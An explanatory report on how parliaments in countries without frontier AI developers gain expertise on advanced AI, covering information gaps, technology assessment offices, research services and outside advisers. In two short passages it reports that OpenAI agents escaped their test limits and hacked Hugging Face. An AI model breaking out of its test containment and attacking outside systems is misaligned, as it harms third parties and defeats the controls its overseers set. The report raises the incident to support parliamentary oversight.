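# How national parliaments without frontier AI developers build expertise on advanced AI

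## What parliaments need to know about advanced AI, and what changes without a domestic developer

Advanced AI now comes up when national parliaments pass laws, question ministers, approve public spending and, under most constitutions, consent to treaties. The subject is hard for any legislature because the technology changes within months and the companies that build it keep much of what they know private. Most legislatures face the further difficulty that these companies are in other countries.

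A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A host country is one where a frontier developer has its headquarters or main research base. The main host country is the United States. The United Kingdom also counts because Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London. A non-host country has no frontier developer, though it may have strong universities, smaller AI companies and sales offices of the large ones. Nearly all national parliaments are in non-host countries.

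### The work that calls for technical knowledge

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, and several legislatures have done this by the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The law presumes that models above this threshold have "high impact capabilities", and their providers take on extra duties.

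A fixed compute threshold may cover many more models within a few years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and that two exceeded 10²⁶. To forecast growth, they assumed that the world's computing power for AI would increase about fourfold a year, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU's threshold, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. However, a model could then fall outside the law because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the model itself had not become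 any safer.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models would probably pass the EU's regulatory threshold within months, and that the European Commission, which can amend the threshold itself, had not committed to doing so. In South Korea, by contrast, the government believed that no model, Korean or foreign, met the technical criteria for the safety duties on high-performance AI when the country's AI law took effect in January 2026, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

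Questioning ministers takes a different kind of preparation. On 7 September 2026 the UK's minister for AI told the House of Commons that, in tests by the government's AI Security Institute, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). A member who wants to follow up has to ask how the testers measured length, what success rate counts as reliable, and whether the test resembled a defended network. Some useful questions are much simpler. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the same minister about OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements exist for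 such incidents and whether the minister thinks they are adequate.

Budget decisions also depend on uncertain technical judgments, such as whether computing capacity at home would give a country a usable substitute if a foreign model disappeared. In March 2026 the Dutch government told its parliament that the budget had no room for the commitment it would need to compete for a €20 billion European fund, meant for up to five "AI gigafactories", or very large computing centres. Members later asked it to reconsider. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, the state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), maintained that the market should pay for gigafactories. Aerdts also named computing power, capital, talent and high-quality data as preconditions for a top-rank European model, so by that account a parliament that funds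 only computers would provide just one of the four.

A House of Commons committee is taking evidence on the UK's part in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, during the country's G20 presidency. It announced the work alongside the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A parliament considering such a convention would want to know whether anyone could check compliance, for instance whether an inspector could tell that a company had kept a promise about a model it uses only internally. If the parliament's country hosts no frontier developer, the promise would bind companies abroad, so how much it achieved would depend on what the host country enforced.

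### Three kinds of expertise

The word "expertise" covers several things that a parliament has to obtain in different ways. One is a general understanding of what a training run is, what a safety test can show and which law applies. Much of this comes from the parliamentary research service, whose staff, often based in the library, answer members' questions and write neutral briefings. A typical example is European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a five-minute guide to when each part of the Act takes effect, which the service last updated in October 2026.

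The ability to judge a contested technical claim is rarer. In June 2026 van Weel and Aerts (2026), two members of the Dutch government, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* that finding software flaws often does not require a frontier model, and cited independent research. In August Aerdts repeated the point but added that companies without frontier models might in time become less able to find and repair flaws. Both statements can be true, and to weigh them a member has to know which flaws the researchers tested, how much help the weaker models had, and how soon the disadvantage might appear. A technology assessment office exists for such questions. It has a standing mandate to study for a parliament what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options.

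Parliaments also need access to non-public facts about models, such as unpublished test results, incident logs and the redacted parts of reports. Even a committee of computer scientists would lack these unless somebody handed them over. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models or studies their risks, may get some of them through model access, which is permission to test a model in ways ordinary customers cannot. But an institute normally answers to a minister. Parliament's own instrument is the select committee, a group of members whom the house appoints to investigate a subject, take evidence and report.

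The Dutch lower house gave a clear example of informed members without access. On 12 June 2026, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Five days later two members, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), sent the government 23 questions in *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*. They linked the shutdown to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and pointed out that the Netherlands had no institute able to test such models itself. They also challenged the EU's headline figure of €200 billion for AI investment as largely repackaged money. The government rejected that description but agreed that the sum was a target that included substantial private investment, and that part of the public money built on existing programmes.

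The members could not get the government's own analysis in public. Aerdts answered on 31 August that the cabinet would discuss its studies of risky dependencies, and any preparations for a cut-off, with the house only in confidence. A confidential briefing is worth having, but members cannot quote it in open debate or ask an outside expert to check it.

### Two information gaps

A parliament in a country without a frontier AI developer faces two information gaps. Frontier developers know more about their models than the country's government does (the developer gap), and the government knows more than parliament does (the government gap).

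The Dutch case shows how little a government may know about AI systems developed abroad. The cabinet had no advance notice of the shutdown, and van Weel and Aerts had already acknowledged that there may be little or no insight into the systems underlying foreign models. Even when a foreign developer is willing to provide access, its government can block it. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but the European Commission confirmed on 1 July 2026 that the invitation had not led to access following the US ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US has since lifted the restrictions, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

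A country's skill in testing AI models may affect whether developers give it access to them. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who thought Anthropic might be limiting access to the best outside testers and contrasted the EU's untried AI Office with the UK institute's record. This is one person's reading of the company's motives, but if he is right, countries should hire testers before they have access.

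Legal powers can partly make up for the lack of a domestic developer, but only for the institutions that hold them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover. The Commission holds the powers over general-purpose models. National governments exchange knowledge with it through a European AI board, and their parliaments are one step further removed from the Commission.

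Secrecy and delay can both contribute to the government gap. osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks* relays a newspaper account that Germany's National Security Council met secretly to review Mythos. In the Netherlands, members of parliament sent questions about Mythos on 24 April 2026 and asked for answers before a round table on cybersecurity on 20 May. The answers came on 1 June because the ministries had not received all the information they needed in time.

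Parliaments in countries with frontier developers also know less than their governments do. Onwurah's letter, for example, asks for information that only the minister could give her committee. These parliaments also know less than the developers, though this gap is narrower than it is for other parliaments. The UK's institute has access agreements with several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. Anthropic then declined to give the committee the unredacted text of an October 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, because it contained commercially sensitive material. The report was by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. On 4 December the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked again in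 *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Some writers expect the gap between governments and parliaments to widen because governments are adopting AI. Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which supports parliaments abroad, argues in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* that ministries are gaining tools to analyse large amounts of information and automate decisions, and that parliaments that do not invest in similar tools fall behind. He adds that parliaments must oversee systems whose workings are opaque. He thinks poorer countries are the most exposed, since they may lack the money and staff to keep up and may come to rely on imported systems. In a passage that PSA Parliaments reproduces, the Westminster Foundation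 and the POPVOX Foundation, a US non-profit, similarly say that executives often adopt AI early and that legislatures are slow to scrutinise what executives adopt.

A related worry is that if AI replaces officials, a committee will have fewer people to call as witnesses and fewer who might warn it that something is wrong. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to reach the US federal workforce eventually.

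De Vrieze's argument is a forecast, unsupported by measurements. As De Vrieze partly acknowledges, parliaments can use the same tools, and a few already use AI to transcribe debates, help draft amendments and sort public submissions. But software that reads documents quickly doesn't help with documents the government withholds, and in the Dutch case the obstacle was confidentiality. Whether AI strengthens ministers relative to parliament probably depends more on a parliament's right to see records than on the tools it buys.

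### Where the line between host and non-host runs

The definition depends on capability and where the main research happens, so some countries with a well-known AI company count as non-hosts.

France comes closest to hosting a frontier developer. Kumar and Manning listed Mistral, a Paris company, among the newcomers training models at the very frontier in April 2025, and that July Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named it beside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as a company whose models the EU rules would cover. By August 2026, however, the Dutch government judged that Europe had no alternative at the level of Fable and Mythos. France is therefore a non-host country for now, though that could change, because it is working with Germany and the Commission on a public-private body to build competitive frontier systems. Its parliament does have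 a serious developer nearby, whose engineers know how large models are made. But having a domestic developer also gives a country a reason to protect it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold for "systemic" models to spare local firms. Independent experts such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured revising the threshold, so the two countries' interest does not settle whether a change was justified.

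Canada is easier to classify as a non-host country. Cohere, in Toronto, builds language models mainly for business customers and does not compete at the highest level of general capability. Canadian members can learn from it how a model company works, but the information they lack about the strongest models is held in the United States. South Korea has several companies that train their own large models, but none is at the frontier, so it is also a non-host country. Its statute does not help classify it, because the government thought no developer anywhere met the threshold.

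Even the United Kingdom is only partly a host. Google DeepMind has an American parent, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. (China is also a host.) In July 2026 another parliamentary report warned that foreign powers could cut off access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).

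Ireland is a non-host country, although several US developers have European offices there, with staff in sales, law and compliance. These offices make it easy to find a company representative, but the main research happens elsewhere, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A regional office may also be of limited help to a parliament that wants non-public facts. Byrne addressed his letter to Anthropic's Head of UK and Ireland, who had just turned down his first request.

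## Setting up a technology assessment office

The job of a technology assessment office includes judging contested technical claims, such as the Dutch government's about Mythos. In Europe, these offices cooperate through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). It had 14 full members and 11 associates in 2024, and 11 of the full members serve national parliaments in countries without frontier AI developers. Most of the world's parliaments have no similar body. A parliament that wants to set one up has to decide who will carry out the assessments and who will choose the topics.

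EPTA's *Organisational rules* distinguish three designs: a permanent committee of members of parliament, a separate unit in the parliament's administration, and an independent institution with a mandate to advise parliament. A full member of EPTA must have its own budget and secretariat, whatever its design. Nentwich's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* compares 15 institutions by their position relative to parliament, the role of members of parliament in studies, their source of funding and how they select topics.

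### Three designs

In France, members of parliament do the assessments themselves. OPECST, the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators. It appoints some of them as rapporteurs, who hold the hearings, travel and sign the report, while a scientific council of outside researchers advises the office. The members who learn about a subject therefore also vote on it, and rival parties can agree on one account of the facts. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a report on AI for the office, was written by a deputy from the National Rally and senators from the Republicans and the Socialists.

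However, members have little time and can lose their seats. The AI study began with two deputies and two senators as rapporteurs. France held an early election to the National Assembly in the summer of 2024, and only one deputy signed the report that November.

Finland's Committee for the Future resembles a technology assessment office, but it is a permanent committee of members of parliament. It studies long-term change of all kinds and relies on universities for much of the research. An older entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes a growing number of regional meetings and a plan for a pool of professors to help with studies. Lithuania's parliament has a committee of the same name. According to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), it has formed a working group to find shortcomings in existing law on AI and assess which sectors need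 guidelines.

Spain's Oficina C works inside parliament, for the Congress of Deputies, and Luxembourg's chamber has its own scientific unit. In-house staff know which bills are coming and can answer follow-up questions the same afternoon, but they depend on the chamber's leadership, and a small team can't know machine learning, gene editing and nuclear waste equally well. Catalonia's regional parliament avoids this staffing problem by having a scientific institution write each report with its own people. Parliamentary officials run the meetings of the parliament's science advisory board and one of its lawyers acts as secretary, according to EPTA's comparative table, which also describes the report-writing arrangement. A small national parliament could do the same without hiring anyone.

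Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, has contracted an outside research institute in Karlsruhe to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) since 1990. It chose an outside institute because it wanted close ties to existing expertise, as much administrative flexibility as possible, and less risk of party influence on the work. The idea took a long time to win support. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* lists a motion for such an office from April 1973, 17 years before the first contract. The responsible committee now puts the work out to tender. In 2023 it chose the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for a further five years, until 31 August 2028, with two partner organisations for some areas.

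According to TAB's *Working method*, its head and staff take no instructions from the Bundestag or their employer when working for the Bundestag. All parliamentary groups decide by consensus which reports to commission and whether to adopt them. Kai Gehring, as chair of the committee, said that this lets members debate new technology "on a common factual basis".

TAB also has the clearest published figures. The German science news service idw put its budget at about €2.6 million a year, including the partners and the reports it commissions from outside experts. In 2023 TAB finished eight projects and published five reports totalling 1,000 pages, 12 short versions, and ten profiles of new topics of about ten pages each. It presented results to committees six times. If the 2023 budget was close to idw's figure, the office spent at most about €325,000 per finished project, and probably much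 less, because the same money paid for the profiles and briefings. A parliament with a few hundred thousand euros a year should therefore plan for short papers and perhaps one full study.

Other countries organize the outside institute differently. The Dutch education ministry funds the Rathenau Institute, TA-SWISS is a foundation under the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences, and the Norwegian Board of Technology is an independent public body that advises both parliament and government. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), part of the Academy of Sciences, monitors new technologies for parliament and writes some of its papers with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB.

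The Swiss Academies argue that technology assessment must be independent of both research and politics. They are hardly neutral about placing an office outside parliament, since TA-SWISS belongs to them, but their point about research is a good one. An institute that depends on research grants has a reason to find that a problem needs more research, while an office inside parliament has less reason to do so.

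A parliament starting from nothing can probably set up an office most quickly by contracting an institute that already has staff, as Austria's parliament does, and having a group of members from every party commission the work, as Germany's does. No design gives an office access to unpublished test results from a developer abroad.

### A French study of AI, from request to follow-up

The OPECST study shows what each step involves, and how much can change while an office works.

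A technology assessment office needs a request from an authorized body to begin a study. In France, the request can come from a parliamentary committee or from the bureau, the governing body, of either chamber. A bureau can act on its own initiative or at the request of a party group's president, 60 deputies or 40 senators. Both bureaux referred the AI study to the office in July 2023, which Sabatou and colleagues call exceptional and attribute to a wish to show support for the office on its 40th anniversary. In Germany, party groups and committees propose topics, and the committee responsible for technology assessment decides.

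The next step is to set the study's scope. The referral covered "new developments" in AI, which the rapporteurs took to mean those since the office's previous report, of March 2017. They did not catalogue applications because there were too many. Even so, the study ranged from the golden servants in the *Iliad* to AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) and compared nearly 20 national strategies. A narrower question, such as what the strongest models could do without supervision and how anyone would know, would have made the study shorter and faster.

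The rapporteurs then spent 14 to 21 April 2024 in New York, Washington and San Francisco, where their list of meetings included four members of Congress, the White House science office, three universities and most of the leading AI companies. The people they met varied in what they could explain. At Google they saw engineers and a robotics director from Google DeepMind, but both OpenAI employees on the list worked in international affairs. Rapporteurs who want to know how a company tests its models should ask to meet the staff who test them.

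According to EPTA's comparative table, TAB's project team reads widely and consults experts, partly to find out where scientists and interest groups disagree. It then recommends to the committee which outside experts should write reports on the central questions. Because the committee has a say in the choice of experts, every party can object if it seems one-sided.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI, because many of the best-informed people work for a developer, own part of a company or want funding for a rival approach. The French report lists the name and post of each person the rapporteurs heard. This shows readers who employs each expert, but not who funds their research or what shares they hold.

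Yann LeCun, for example, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the rapporteurs heard him for the 2024 report. He expected progress to slow down, and compared this to hitting a layer of granite while digging, as Sabatou recalled at a follow-up hearing, OPECST's *Audition publique sur « Où va l’IA »* (2026). By then LeCun had left Meta and founded a company to develop "world models", an alternative to large language models. His forecast may well have been sincere, but it also suited his own research programme. The rapporteurs also had the opposing view of Yoshua Bengio, who thought that artificial general intelligence might arrive very soon. An office could ask every expert to declare funding, shareholdings and consultancies, and print the answers beside their names.

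Other members of the office reviewed the text at a single meeting on 28 November 2024, and the office adopted it that day, as recorded in OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). Members are well placed to judge whether recommendations are workable, but less so to catch technical errors. At the 2026 hearing, the computer scientist Jean Ponce praised the summary of the report but said its claim that industry dominates AI research was false, at least for computer vision and robotics. He accepted that academic laboratories struggle to find the computing power for large language models. An outside referee might have raised his objection with the rapporteurs before publication.

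The office produced a very long report containing a 16-page summary, and a separate short version (OPECST, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, 2024). Five of the report's 18 recommendations concerned the AI summit that France was to host on 10 and 11 February 2025, so members had about ten weeks to press the government on them.

The table sets the study beside the main releases from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

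| Date | The OPECST study | Major model releases |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Both bureaux refer the study | |
| October 2023 | The office names four rapporteurs | |
| November 2023 | | GPT-4 Turbo |
| December 2023 | | Gemini 1.0 |
| February 2024 | | Gemini 1.5 |
| March 2024 | | Claude 3 |
| April 2024 | Visit to the United States | Llama 3 |
| May 2024 | | GPT-4o |
| June 2024 | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
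| July 2024 | | Llama 3.1 |
| September 2024 | | o1-preview |
| November 2024 | The office adopts the report | |

Nine major AI releases came out between referral and adoption, four of them after the month of the American visit. The rapporteurs estimated that AI underwent a revolution every three months on average, which would mean about five during their study. They kept revising the text, which covers a feature that xAI added to its Grok 2 model as late as October 2024.

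The report's explanations of how neural networks learn have held up well, but its forecasts have held up less well. One heading refers to growing capabilities and "the probability of plateaus", but no plateau had come by the hearing in April 2026. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, said at the hearing that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national institute for computer science, said that within a year they had moved from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher.

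That hearing was the follow-up to the report. The last of the report's 18 recommendations is that OPECST permanently monitor the government's AI policy, which the National Assembly's law committee had also proposed. Two of the three rapporteurs led the discussion, and the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined. The hearing came 16 months after the report, about as long as the study had taken.

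### What the offices have published on advanced AI

EPTA's 2024 report is the broadest joint work. Nineteen members answered the same three sets of questions, which covered political campaigns and public debate, the use of AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. The Norwegian Board of Technology coordinated the work. Representatives of 27 parliaments were due to discuss the report in Oslo on 21 October 2024.

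Much of EPTA's report concerns how parties and officials use AI. EPTA found that AI has had no lasting or systematic influence on elections so far, but thought it too early to dismiss the danger, because AI-generated content circulates in closed groups where nobody can measure it. It also warned that exaggerated talk of disinformation could itself damage trust. One example of AI use in parliaments was a French language model that summarises amendments and sends them to the right committee and ministry. It cut a job of 6 to 10 hours to 15 minutes.

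The part on democratic control is the most relevant to a country without frontier developers. It notes that only a handful of companies, mostly American, have the skills, data and computing power to build leading models. The responses it describes mainly add supply, through national supercomputers and through language models that Poland, Spain, Switzerland and others are training on their own data. It also predicts that energy, water and communications systems that depend on AI will largely have to run on models under domestic control.

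The strongest models and their dangers get less space. The summary for policymakers notes that researchers struggle to predict what generative AI can do now or will do later, and it briefly describes the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. It does not mention loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This may be partly because each member wrote about its own country's policies, and for nearly all of them the strongest models are developed abroad.

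The French study gives the subject more attention. Its section on artificial general intelligence and existential risk takes up about 12 pages, compared with about 6 on the labour market and 16 on culture and copyright. According to one heading, general intelligence is possible but not certain, which makes existential risk "even less probable". This is true if such a risk requires general intelligence, because it then also depends on a second uncertain step. But that does not show that the risk is small enough to ignore, and a less capable system can also escape its operators' control. The study's first recommendation is that the Paris summit abandon an approach "exclusively" focused on risks.

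Austria's ITA was also dismissive at first. Its brief for parliament on generative AI (ÖAW-ITA, 2023, updated November 2024) describes machines hostile to humans as fantasies far from the current state of research. But hostility is a poor test of danger, because OpenAI's agents did not need to be hostile to hack Hugging Face in 2026.

Both the Austrian and the German office reported on AI agents early in 2025. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), a six-page paper for the Austrian parliament, explains that agents use tools, make plans and can pursue goals without close human supervision. Three months earlier, Hille's *Large Action Models* (2025) had described systems for the Bundestag that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It focuses on one design, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. At the French hearing, Gerbeau described agents built on ordinary large language models,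 which either act themselves or direct other agents. Hille had identified the trend, but a member of parliament who remembered only the architecture would have been looking for a different kind of system from the one Gerbeau described.

EPTA's home page and *Documents* page list 15 recent projects and policy briefs from its members. Three have AI in the title: a German project on the potential and risks of agents, another on AI-assisted law-making, and a German brief on simultaneous interpreting. A Swiss brief deals with social scoring by the state. Judging by the titles, only the project on agents is about what advanced models can do on their own, two or three concern public institutions, and none concerns jobs or the media. No title mentions loss of control, though the project on agents could well cover it. The list is too short to represent all the network's work since 2024.

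In Austria, the emphasis shifted between the 2025 and 2026 editions of ÖAW-ITA's *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*. The 2025 edition covered AI agents and humanoid robots, among other topics. The May 2026 edition includes the loss of skills and entry-level jobs, and social AI agents as a remedy for loneliness.

The French office has discussed loss of control but has not yet devoted a study to it. In April 2026, Gerbeau listed it with cybersecurity and regulation among the questions that AI agents raise. Raja Chatila, a member of the office's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible and pointed to a later presentation on AI safety.

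Technology assessment offices have a sensible reason to prefer studying AI's effects on jobs, schools and public services. A parliament can quickly change the rules for an employment agency's chatbot, but it cannot regulate a training run in California. However, the same parliament may soon have to vote on a convention about the most capable AI models, or question a minister about an incident involving one. If it wants an assessment of the risk of losing control of AI before then, it will probably have to commission one specifically on that topic.

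### Slow studies, unwanted topics and lost support

Slowness is the most obvious weakness, though the office is not always to blame. In May 2023, ITA gave the Austrian parliament a small assessment of generative AI and politics and advised it to take up the issue. Parliament ordered a full study about a year later, in spring 2024. ITA had asked for roughly half that time to do the work. An interim report followed in June, and the members' advisory group on foresight and technology assessment discussed it in July. The final study, on what generative AI might do to democracy, was due in October, just after the general election on 29 September.

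A slow study can still be useful if it comes out before a decision is made. The French report took much longer than the Austrian one but was published in time for the Paris summit. An office should therefore ask at the start which vote, negotiation or budget the study is for, and plan back from the date of that decision.

An office also risks producing a good report that no member wanted. The Norwegian Board of Technology and the Rathenau Institute largely set their own programmes, which lets them raise subjects that politicians have overlooked but makes this risk greater. Germany's consensus rule reduces it, because every parliamentary group has agreed to the topic in advance. However, the rule also lets a group hold up a subject it finds embarrassing or far-fetched. Loss of control over AI seemed far-fetched to many politicians until recently, so a consensus rule may have kept it off the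 agenda in some places, though there is no direct evidence of that.

Some offices have lost their political support altogether. The Danish Board of Technology was well known abroad for its consensus conferences, at which panels of citizens question experts and write up their conclusions. It lost its state funding, and Denmark abolished it in June 2012. It was replaced by a non-profit foundation, which is listed in EPTA's comparative table as a corporate foundation, a Danish legal form that relies on commercial income. The foundation is now called Democracy X and remains an associate member of EPTA. It can still advise parliament, but because it depends on project income, it has to work on what clients will pay for.

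The Flemish Parliament in Belgium abolished its Institute for Society and Technology with effect from 2013. That institute was attached to the parliament, while the Danish board was outside the Danish parliament, so neither position was enough to protect an office. Being well known was not enough either. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even though it was the model for many European offices.

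A new office can make itself harder to close. TAB has a fixed contract, so a hostile majority would have to break it or wait for it to run out. This protection is weaker whenever the contract comes up for renewal, next in 2028. The consensus rule also gives opposition parties, which may be in government after the next election, a share in the work. Regular contact with members probably helps too. In 2023 the group of members that oversees TAB met ten times to discuss its work.

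### Shorter and earlier work

The offices mainly deal with slowness by publishing shorter pieces. TAB scans for new technologies and describes the promising ones in profiles of about ten pages, of which Hille's was number 78. Austria's monitoring reports give each topic about six pages and update older topics when something changes, as the 2026 edition did with AI and loneliness. An office can write a six-page piece in weeks, and it is short enough for a member to read on the way to a committee meeting.

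TAB has also added a "resilience radar" to look for trends and threats that could lead to systemic risks. It should cover events like the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because a ministry or hospital that relied on one of these foreign models would have had to replace it overnight. TAB's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* also describes wider cooperation and digital formats, through which the office hopes to reach more people.

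Short papers work best when they lead to longer studies. Austria's sequence of a small assessment, an interim report and a full study gave members something to read at each stage, but it would have worked better if parliament had responded to the first warning sooner. A parliament could set itself a deadline, for example by requiring the responsible committee to decide within a month of each scan which topics need a full study. TAB's 2025 profile on AI agents and the later German project on their potential and risks follow a similar order.

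A hearing is even quicker. OPECST updated its 2024 report in a single public session, whose minutes run to about 30 pages. But the value of a hearing depends on who is invited. The four speakers on recent progress came from French laboratories and universities, and all supported "frugal" AI, which needs less data and computing power. Sabatou asked them whether this was an excuse for Europe's smaller investments. None thought so, although Laurent Simon, a professor in Bordeaux, conceded that a model's first training on human language cannot be frugal. Someone who had trained a frontier model might have answered Sabatou differently.

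## Using research services, science advisers and outside groups

A parliament without a technology assessment office can still get advice on AI from its research service, from specialists it hires or borrows, and from the companies and campaign groups that request meetings. Companies and campaign groups give advice for free and are often the first to offer it, but they also want something from the members they advise.

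### How a research service handles an AI question

Canada's Library of Parliament serves both the House of Commons and the Senate. Its analysts answer individual members' questions in confidence. For committees, they write background notes, suggest questions for witnesses and draft reports. The library also publishes summaries of bills, including Bill C-27 of 2022, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The Australian Parliamentary Library and the research service of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, publish similar summaries.

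Suppose a member asks whether Canada should support a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The analyst cannot recommend a position, so they start by identifying questions that research can answer, such as what the treaty would prohibit, which existing treaties restrict a technology and how inspectors check compliance with them, and where AI researchers disagree about the danger. The analyst then reads the public sources, perhaps telephones a university researcher, and drafts a few pages setting out the options. A colleague checks the draft for errors and bias before the member gets it.

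Parliamentary research services are most useful where there is a good public record. Fotios Fitsilis, a department head in the Greek parliament's scientific service, argues that research services can supply much of the analysis that members need to regulate algorithms. His book, Fitsilis (2020), *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, compares eight cases, including Volkswagen's emissions software and Uber. He has an interest in the conclusion, but his doctorate in electrical engineering and his qualifications in law and economics also support it. However, courts or regulators had already dealt with his cases and published their reasons. An analyst assessing a new frontier model may have little to go on except the developer's own account.

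Neutrality can also mislead members if the analyst gives two positions equal space when the evidence mostly favours one. But an analyst who weighs the evidence may draw complaints that the library has taken sides. A service can reduce both risks by recording, for each disputed claim, who makes it, what evidence they offer and what would show that they were wrong.

### Hiring and borrowing technical people

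A research service that lacks someone who understands machine learning can add one in several ways. The costs and delays below are rough estimates and will vary with local pay and hiring rules.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Independence | When the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science adviser to parliament | A senior salary, perhaps an assistant | Months to recruit, then days per question | High if all parties agree on the appointment and the term is fixed | The post survives, but the contacts may not |
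| Academic on secondment | Part or all of a salary, which a university or research funder may share | A few months to arrange | Depends on who funds the academic's own research | The academic goes back to the university and can still take calls |
| Fellow in a member's office | A stipend, often from an outside funder | Depends on the yearly intake | Serves one member, and the funder may have an interest | The knowledge goes too, unless the office keeps good notes |
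| Specialist adviser for one inquiry | Daily fees | A few weeks | The committee can check for conflicts on one subject | Nobody is left to follow up the report |

A government's chief scientist, such as Canada's Chief Science Advisor, advises the government, so a parliamentary committee that wants to challenge a minister's technical claims needs an adviser who does not work for ministers. A parliamentary adviser trained in biology will still need help with AI, but may know whom to ask.

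Pairing schemes cost much less than secondments. Australia and Canada both hold events called Science Meets Parliament, where researchers spend a short time with members. Members won't learn to judge an AI safety test in a day, but they will meet someone who can and whom they can contact later.

India's LAMP fellowship (Legislative Assistants to Members of Parliament) gives individual members a full-time researcher. PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit in New Delhi, runs it and places recent graduates with members for about 11 months. Fellows work on the same issues as their member, and most are not technical specialists. Another parliament could use the same design to place people with a background in machine learning, but it would have to decide who may pay them. A fellow whose stipend comes from an AI company, or from a foundation that campaigns on AI, may make other members suspicious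 even if the fellow is honest, as privately funded fellowships have in the US Congress.

For a parliament with an AI bill due within months, a specialist adviser is probably the best choice. Committees of the Canadian House of Commons can hire experts under the house's standing orders, and Australian Senate committees can appoint people with specialist knowledge if the Senate's president approves. The main weakness is that the committee may lose the adviser's knowledge when the adviser leaves. To retain it, a committee can have a permanent analyst work beside the adviser throughout the inquiry and keep the notes, including who was useful and which claims turned out to be wrong.

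### A campaign group in Canada's parliament

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence because it believes the technology could cause human extinction. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, describes its method in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). The group contacts lawmakers without an introduction, briefs them on the danger and asks them to take a public position. Fewer than 15 people do this work across several countries.

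ControlAI's Canadian work depends largely on Samuel Buteau, a former safety researcher at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, where he worked with Yoshua Bengio. Writing as Ishual (2026), he published his latest figures on 27 November 2026 in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*. Since July 2025 he had given more than 200 briefings and had met over 135 Canadian lawmakers, roughly three in ten of all members and senators, for at least half an hour each. He briefed 34 in February 2026, which ControlAI describes as more than any other non-profit's whole Canadian operation briefed that month.

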